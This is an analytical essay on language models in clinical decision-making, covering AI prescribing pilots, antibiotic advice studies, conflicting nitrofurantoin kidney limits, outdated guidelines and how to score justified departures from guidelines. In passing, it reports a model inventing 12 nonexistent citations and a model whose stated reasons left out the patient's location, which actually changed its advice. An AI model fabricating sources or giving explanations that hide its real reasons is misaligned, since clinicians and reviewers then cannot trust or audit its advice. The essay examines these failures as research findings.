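Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed notes from 2,000 of the trial's visits. The notes written with AI Consult were more likely to contain an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. But clinical officers could copy the tool's suggestions into the note, so the notes may have improved more than the care. Antibiotic prescribing for fever barely changed, at 76% of feverish patients with the tool and 79% without it, and the share of correct decisions did not differ significantly. Average spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents a patient,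 more than the 4 cents it cost to run the model.

The physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated 92% as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. They then judged whether each clinical officer had been right to follow or reject the advice:

| What the clinical officer did | Alerts | Decision justified |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 195 | 180 (92%) |
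| Followed it partly | 573 | 86 (15%) |
| Did not follow it | 232 | 18 (8%) |

Clinicians at Penda ignored good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. A few of the departures that the panel rejected may have had unrecorded reasons, which is one argument for asking for a reason with each override. Acting on a red alert means changing a plan the clinical officer has already made, so it is easier to carry on. Approving too readily could still be a serious problem elsewhere, because agreeing is easiest when a model drafts the plan and the doctor only has to sign it.

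### Models and antibiotic decisions

Much of the evidence on models' antibiotic advice compares it with specialists' advice, not with a hospital's written policy. *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases*, a systematic review, covers 12 studies of this kind and reports average agreement of about 50%. In one, GPT-4 advised on 44 real patients, and 16% of its recommendations were potentially harmful, for example because the drug would not work against the bacteria. In another, on 84 cases of positive blood cultures, 13% of the models' recommendations were harmful or inadequate, compared with 4% of the experts'.

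Most of the errors in the blood culture study involved a missing heart scan for patients whose infection might have spread to the heart or blood vessels. A formulary check would have missed all of these errors because they did not concern the choice of drug. In a test with only seven patients, GPT-4o chose the same antibiotics as the specialists every time but misjudged the isolation precautions for five of them. Isolation precautions depend partly on local infection control policy, which a model cannot apply unless the hospital supplies it. These studies used older models and mostly tested general knowledge, so they don't show how well a current model would follow a policy in its prompt. But they suggest that a hospital should check the whole plan, including tests and precautions, and not only the choice of drug.

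### Utah's closed list and staged review

On 5 October 2026, the start-up Nolla Health launched a one-year pilot in Utah in which AI issues first prescriptions for acne. Patients answer questions about their health and scan their faces with a phone, and the system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the pilot covers mild to moderate acne and that a human doctor takes over severe or complex cases.

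Physician review becomes less strict over three stages, as the company describes them in ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026). For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it. In the second stage, for up to 500 patients, the system prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least once a week. In the third, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or a referral to a human. To move up a stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

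The closed list and the review cover different risks. The list keeps the system from prescribing oral acne drugs, some of which have serious side effects, but it can't stop the system from prescribing an acne cream for a rash that isn't acne. A physician who looks at the photographs may catch that error. However, the 95% target measures whether physicians approve a prescription already in front of them. Their agreement would be more convincing if they wrote their own prescription before seeing the system's.

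The number of patients is also too small to rule out rare harms. If none of the first 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. After 500 patients without one, it could still be about 0.6%. In the third stage, each wrong prescription that causes no reported problem has a one-in-ten chance of being in the sample that physicians review. If the system makes the same mistake ten times, the chance that a physician sees at least one is 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's medical adviser said the company had tested the system on more than 10,000 cases before the pilot, which is reassuring only if those cases resembled the patients who now sign up.

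The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), requires Nolla to obey every law that the contract does not expressly waive, including any that changes during the pilot. If a change in the law affects the contract and the parties can't agree on an amendment, the contract ends. Nolla needs all parties' signatures to change its treatment proposal or safety protocol, and must keep its test systems separate from the ones patients use.

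Utah's earlier pilot, with the company Doctronic, lets AI renew existing prescriptions from a list of 192 drugs. According to HLTH (2026), independent pharmacists and state regulators checked the list, and clinicians were to review the first 250 renewals, then a 10% sample. The Utah Medical Board (2026) still objected that each renewal needs a fresh assessment, because patients who keep renewing may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. This is a fair criticism of closed lists, since a drug can remain on the list after a particular patient no longer needs it.

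Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the system generally agreed with physicians in the pilot's first five months. But the sample was small and Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing, so Utah has started an independent review.

Nolla's adviser told KSL that a similar service might one day suit urinary tract infections. A short list of antibiotics would be easy to write, but the safety of a patient with cystitis also depends on kidney function, measured as eGFR, which a face scan or questionnaire cannot provide.

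### What accreditors ask of hospitals

The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit founded by clinicians, published voluntary joint guidance in September 2025. In *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, Yoo, Ratican and colleagues list its subjects as governance, privacy and transparency, data security, reporting of safety events, and assessment of risk and bias. According to the trade magazine 24x7, hospitals should also have policies on validating AI locally and monitoring it in use. Local validation is especially important for a hospital's own rules, because a supplier's general test results do not show whether a model follows that hospital's antibiotic policy, for example.

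In June 2026, the Joint Commission began offering a voluntary certification based on this guidance, as Digital Health Insights' *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification* (2026) reports. CHAI published playbooks with more practical detail on oversight committees, risk assessments, managing a system from purchase to retirement, data use and supervising outside suppliers.

The law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman notes that the certification assesses the hospital's governance and does not approve individual products or uses. A certified hospital with an excellent committee could therefore still have a chatbot that applies the wrong kidney limit. Certification makes it more likely that someone is responsible for finding the error, but the hospital still has to test the chatbot.

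England's binding standard, DCB0160, predates language models. It requires an NHS organisation that deploys health software to appoint a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician, and to keep a hazard log and a written safety case. In the European Union, once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, hospitals that use high-risk AI systems will have to assign competent people to oversee them, monitor how they work and keep their logs for at least six months.

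## When guidelines conflict, age or do not fit the patient

Checking a model's output against a standard protects patients only if the standard is right for them. Official bodies publish different kidney-function limits for nitrofurantoin, and the cystitis patient qualifies for the drug under some but not others.

### Different limits for the same drug

The UK limit for nitrofurantoin uses eGFR and the US limit uses creatinine clearance. Both measures start from a blood test for creatinine, a waste product. Laboratories report eGFR for a standard body size, without using the patient's weight. Doctors usually calculate creatinine clearance with the Cockcroft-Gault formula, which for a woman is

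creatinine clearance = (140 − age) × weight in kg × 1.04 / blood creatinine in µmol/l

The cystitis patient has an eGFR of 52 and a creatinine clearance of about 50, but the two figures can differ much more in a small, older patient. A woman of 80 who weighs 50 kg and has a creatinine of 95 has an eGFR of about 50 but a creatinine clearance of about 33 (60 × 50 × 1.04 / 95).

The MHRA's limit is an eGFR of 45, while the American label, in RemedyRepack's version, still uses a creatinine clearance of 60. The Beers Criteria, the American Geriatrics Society's list of drugs that may be unsuitable for older adults, once advised against the drug below 60 as well, according to the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences. The limit in the 2023 edition is 30, as shown in the Missouri Department of Health and Senior Services' *Antimicrobial Agents Included in the American Geriatrics Society's 2023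 Updated Beer's Criteria*.

Medsafe, New Zealand's regulator, has published a limit of 60 for nitrofurantoin using two different measures of kidney function. *Update on nitrofurantoin use in renal impairment* records that Medsafe's advisory committee kept the limit at a creatinine clearance of 60 in 2015, a year after the British change, because it saw no public health need for wider access. In an article for prescribers, Medsafe (2020) gives the limit as an eGFR of 60.

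| Standard | Limit | Woman of 58 (eGFR 52, clearance 50) | Woman of 80 (eGFR 50, clearance 33) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHRA, UK | eGFR 45 | Permitted | Permitted |
| US label | Clearance 60 | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Beers Criteria 2023, US | Clearance 30 | Too young for the list | Permitted |
| Medsafe, New Zealand | 60, by either measure | Ruled out | Ruled out |

The older woman's case is less clear than the table suggests. For patients aged 75 and over, the MHRA's *Prescribing medicines in renal impairment* advises doctors to adjust doses using creatinine clearance, but the MHRA's nitrofurantoin notice gives no creatinine clearance limit. A model that compared her clearance of 33 with the eGFR limit of 45 would be mixing two different measures.

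The stricter American limit is not based on better evidence. *Myth Busting in Infectious Diseases* traces it to small studies from the 1950s and 1960s. These measured how much of the drug patients excreted, mostly after a single dose, and did not establish a clear link between creatinine clearance and clinical outcomes. The 1988 label for Macrodantin, another brand of nitrofurantoin, set the limit at 40, while the 2003 Macrobid label set it at 60.

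Panels can also reach different conclusions from the same research. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) gives the example of osteoporosis. The American guideline combines bone density with a fracture-risk calculator that uses about ten variables, while the guideline for German-speaking countries uses one with about 50 more. A review of guidelines on preventing cardiovascular disease, which Xie and Du cite, sorted the recommendations into 124 groups and found consistent advice in only 44.

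### When the model does not know the country

A question typed in English could come from Leeds or Chicago. To test how the language of a question affects the advice, Wong (2026), in *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, described the same symptoms, including two weeks of headache with blurred vision and nausea, to Gemini 3.5 Flash in six languages, 30 times in each. The model rated their severity about equally in every language, but it recommended an emergency room in 30% of the English and Arabic runs and in none of the Japanese or Hindi ones. Stating that the English-speaking patient was in Tokyo cut the rate to 7%. Location never appeared in the model's stated reasons.

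Wong concludes that the model infers a country from the language and applies that country's medical habits. This is probably only part of the explanation, because the rate still ranged from 40% in English to 97% in Chinese when he added a sentence placing the patient in the United States. The experiment covers only one model and one set of symptoms.

Wong proposes giving the model the patient's location or having it ask. For the cystitis patient, the model should ask where she is being treated, because the answer changes the advice. If nobody answers, it should give both limits, each with its country and measure, and leave the choice to a clinician who knows the local rules. Defaulting to the stricter limit is not necessarily safer, because it may lead to her being given a broader antibiotic with its own risks. If her eGFR and creatinine clearance were both 90, the model would not need to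 ask, because every standard in the table would permit the drug.

Bergamaschi and colleagues told the models which region applied, but they still did worse on international advice than on American advice. Web search raised adherence on the international cases by 4.2 percentage points. Putting the right regional edition in the prompt raised it by 18.9 points, but even then the models followed the international advice in only 77% of cases.

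### Several illnesses at once

Suppose the cystitis patient also takes ramipril, an ACE inhibitor, for high blood pressure. A guideline on blood pressure supports the ramipril, and NICE's guideline on urinary infections lists trimethoprim as an alternative to nitrofurantoin when resistance is unlikely. Both drugs can raise blood potassium, which can disturb the heart's rhythm if it gets too high, and weak kidneys make a rise more likely. The Beers Criteria advise caution when older people with reduced kidney function take an ACE inhibitor with a combination product that contains trimethoprim. A model that consulted each guideline separately could recommend both drugs without accounting for this risk.

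Xie and Du built a system to find contradictions between guidelines automatically. They tested it on 12 Chinese guidelines covering SGLT2 inhibitors, drugs for diabetes that also protect the heart and kidneys. A language model first extracts each drug recommendation and matches its terms to official codes. It then writes the recommendation as a rule:

C ⇒ A

C is the condition, such as "has type 2 diabetes and an eGFR between 30 and 45", and A is the action, such as "recommend an SGLT2 inhibitor". A solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together, compares the rules in pairs. If one rule allows a drug and the other prohibits it, the solver checks whether any possible patient could meet both conditions. It also checks whether a patient could meet one condition without the other. The answers determine the type of conflict:

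| Type | Patients the two rules cover | Pairs found |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | Exactly the same group | 37 |
| Implication | One group lies entirely inside the other | 115 |
| Local | The groups overlap, but each has members outside the other | 2,442 |

In one local conflict, the first rule recommends an SGLT2 inhibitor for diabetes with chronic kidney disease, and the second contraindicates it for symptomatic low blood pressure. Neither rule is wrong by itself, and they contradict each other only in a patient with all three conditions.

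Local conflicts make up about 94% of the total, though the paper's abstract gives 90.6%. The large number can mislead, because one contraindication conflicts with every recommendation for the same drug. Many of these pairs are probably ordinary exceptions that appear in a different document. Finding them is still useful, because a retrieval system that returned only the kidney guideline would miss the warning about blood pressure.

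Xie and Du corrected the rules by hand before counting the conflicts. Of 565 rules that an expert audited, the model had translated 80.1% exactly. In more than half of the faulty ones, it had left out context, such as "has type 2 diabetes" in a recommendation printed under a heading about diabetes.

Even with uncorrected rules, the system reached an F1 score of 0.861 for detecting conflicts, compared with 0.298 for GPT-5. GPT-5 was usually right when it reported a conflict, but it found only 19% of the conflicts in the test set. The comparison favours the system because Xie and Du drew the test pairs from its output and then had experts correct them, so conflicts it missed were unlikely to be included. Only 20 of the 97 conflicts in the test set were local.

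The method has a more basic limit for patients like the woman on ramipril. It treats two rules as conflicting only if they concern the same drug or strategy, so it would treat a rule for ramipril and a rule for trimethoprim as independent. The solver would detect the danger only if the collection also contained a rule against combining the two drugs.

The paper has "resolution" in its title, but it leaves resolving the conflicts to future work. Logic can show that no prescription satisfies both rules, but it can't determine whether this patient's kidneys or her blood pressure matters more this week. Someone with clinical authority has to decide that, either once for all similar patients or case by case.

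### Superseded recommendations

Bergamaschi and colleagues compared the December 2025 and September 2026 American editions of BMJ Best Practice and found that the clinical advice had changed in substance in 140 of 354 topics. Most guideline panels revise their documents less often, but small changes can be easy to miss. NICE's guideline on lower urinary tract infections is still dated 2018, although NICE changed its nitrofurantoin entries in 2019 and added links to safety advice on the drug in May 2025.

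Without any guideline text, the Gemini models followed the revised advice in an average of 71% of scenarios about such changes. Web search added 4.6 percentage points, and providing the revised text added 15.

Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, measured how often models choose outdated advice. They wrote 721 multiple-choice questions from pairs of guideline editions. Each question offered the current recommendation, the outdated one, two wrong answers and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time and the outdated one 15.1%. GPT-4o, an older model, chose the outdated one only 7.6% of the time, largely because it answered "I don't know" to more than a third of the questions. Excluding "I don't know" responses, GPT-4o was right slightly more often than GPT-5, 83% against 80%.

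Accuracy was gradually lower the newer the guideline, with no sudden drop at a model's training cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that recent guidelines appear less often in the training text. A developer therefore cannot assume that a model knows everything published before its cutoff.

The models recalled an earlier edition's recommendations only 25% to 54% as accurately as current advice. This is a serious weakness if a hospital or court wants to know whether a treatment met the standard at the time.

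Withdrawn advice is especially hard to correct. Huang and colleagues describe a European guideline that in 2024 suggested considering the drug sacituzumab govitecan for a type of bladder cancer. The panel removed the advice in 2025, after the American approval for that use was withdrawn. A model trained on the earlier edition may still suggest the drug, and a search of the new edition may find nothing that contradicts the suggestion.

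Guideline panels could use language models to keep up with research, but the evidence supports only some uses. In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, two models predicted 37% and 40% of the 30 substantive changes in the revised German lymphoma guideline. One, o4-mini-high, also cited 12 studies that did not exist. The trial results it reported were 85% accurate in the first half of its draft but 38% accurate in the second.

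The models did far better on narrower tasks. The best model extracted details from individual trials with 99% accuracy, and when proofreading, the two models together found a median of 16.5 genuine language and formatting errors per guideline. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may write better drafts. For now, a panel has better reason to use a model to extract data and proofread than to decide what to recommend.

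### Race in kidney and lung formulas

An official standard can cause harm while it is still in force. The old eGFR formula, for example, multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients. In the United States, patients can start accumulating waiting time for a kidney transplant when their eGFR falls to 20. The formula would raise a Black patient's result from 18 to 20.9, so her waiting time would not start. In 2021, American kidney societies recommended a formula without race.

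Lung tests had a similar problem. Software commonly lowered the expected lung capacity of Black patients by 10% to 15%. Suppose a Black man breathes out 3.1 litres and the expected figure before adjustment is 4.0. His result is 78% of expected, just below the 80% cut-off that many doctors have used. If the software lowers the expected figure by 12%, to 3.52 litres, his result rises to 88% and looks normal. The American Thoracic Society recommended race-neutral reference values in 2023.

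A benchmark based on the old standards would have given a model a higher score for applying these adjustments. Wong cites two studies that found related faults in earlier models. Omiye and colleagues (2023) found that language models repeated debunked claims about biological differences between races, and Zack and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 made race-based clinical decisions when the prompt stated a patient's race. Neither study tested 2026 models, so they do not show whether current models still do this. A hospital can check its own system by submitting the same creatinine result several times and changing only the patient's race.

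Removing race from a formula also has disadvantages. A Black woman whose eGFR falls from 47.5 to 41 without the adjustment may reach a transplant list sooner, but she no longer meets NICE's usual minimum for nitrofurantoin.

A model should not delete every mention of ancestry. Nitrofurantoin can destroy red blood cells in people who lack the enzyme G6PD, and the UK's Specialist Pharmacy Service lists the deficiency as a contraindication. According to the US label, 10% of Black people have the deficiency. By that figure, a model that withheld the drug from all Black patients would deny it to the 90% who do not have the deficiency. Ancestry may be a reason to ask about the deficiency or test for it, but the test result should decide whether to withhold the drug.

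### Reasons to depart from a guideline

A weak recommendation allows for informed patients to choose differently. A model that recommends the panel's suggested option to every patient ignores the recommendation's grade, even though it follows the wording.

Trials also leave out many of the people doctors treat, such as pregnant women and frail patients with several illnesses. Guideline panels then have to use judgement to extend the results to these patients. The American nitrofurantoin label, for example, states that there are no adequate, well-controlled studies in pregnant women. A guideline may still be the best available advice for such patients, but a doctor has more room to depart from it than if the trials had included people like them.

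Patients can have good reasons to weigh a treatment's risks differently from a guideline panel. A seamstress with diabetes might prefer fosfomycin to nitrofurantoin because nitrofurantoin's label lists diabetes among the conditions that may make nerve damage more likely. The risk from three days of treatment is small, but it may matter more to her because her work depends on the feeling in her fingers.

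The main argument for strict conformity is that nobody can audit an unexplained departure. If a model recommends fosfomycin without giving a reason, a reviewer cannot tell whether it took the patient's diabetes into account or missed the first-choice drug. This argument is strong against unexplained departures but weaker when the model gives a reason, because a reviewer can then check whether the fact it cites is in the record and whether it justifies the change.

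However, the stated reason may not be the real one. In Wong's experiment, changing the patient's location changed the advice, but the model's explanations never mentioned the location.

### Scoring a reasoned departure

Bergamaschi and colleagues accept clinically appropriate alternatives, but their scale does not require an explanation. A stricter score could give credit for a departure only if it passes three tests:

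credit = F × J × S

F is 1 if the stated fact is in the patient's record, J is 1 if that fact justifies departing from the recommendation, and S is 1 if the alternative is safe for this patient. Otherwise each is 0. An answer that departs from the recommendation earns no credit if any of the three is 0. An answer that follows the guideline earns 1 unless something in the record makes the recommended treatment wrong.

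The table applies this proposal to the cystitis patient if she once had jaundice from nitrofurantoin and could safely take fosfomycin:

| Model's answer | Simple adherence to NICE's table | Score that allows departures |
|---|---|---|
| Nitrofurantoin, because her eGFR is above 45 | 1 | 0 |
| Fosfomycin, because of the earlier jaundice | 0 | 1 |
| Fosfomycin, with no reason | 0 | 0 |
| Fosfomycin, because of an invented kidney transplant | 0 | 0 |

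Giving nothing for the third answer is debatable, since the patient gets a safe drug. A benchmark could report safety separately.

Each test case should have a second version that omits the decisive fact. If the record does not mention jaundice, the model should go back to recommending nitrofurantoin. A model that still chooses fosfomycin and gives a different reason was probably not relying on the jaundice in the original case. Clinicians should agree on the acceptable reasons before the test, because a language model judging the answers might accept any reason that sounds medical.

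### Adherence and patients' health

Clinicians themselves often depart from written advice. The physicians in Bergamaschi and colleagues' study matched the reference in only about half the cases, even though they could consult ordinary medical sources.

Better adherence does not always produce a measurable benefit either. In the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, treatment plans improved without a clear reduction in treatment failures, perhaps because failures were already rare. Following more recommendations can also be expensive. Bergamaschi and colleagues cite research in which language models recommended more tests and referrals than the treating physicians did, substantially increasing projected costs. In another study they cite, physicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective than those of a conversational AI.

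The benefit also depends on which recommendation the model follows. When good trials support a treatment, giving it to similar patients should improve their health. The case is weaker for a limit that a panel inferred from laboratory measurements, as may be true of the UK's kidney-function limit for nitrofurantoin. *Risk of adverse outcomes following urinary tract infection in older people*, a study of linked health records, found no evidence to support the limit. Patients who took nitrofurantoin had a lower risk of acute kidney injury than those who took trimethoprim.

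Doctors chose the drugs in that study, so the patients who received nitrofurantoin may have been healthier to begin with. A randomised trial in patients with an eGFR between 30 and 44 would be a better test. Without one, a model in Britain should apply the limit by default, but benchmark designers have little basis for marking every well-documented exception as a mistake.
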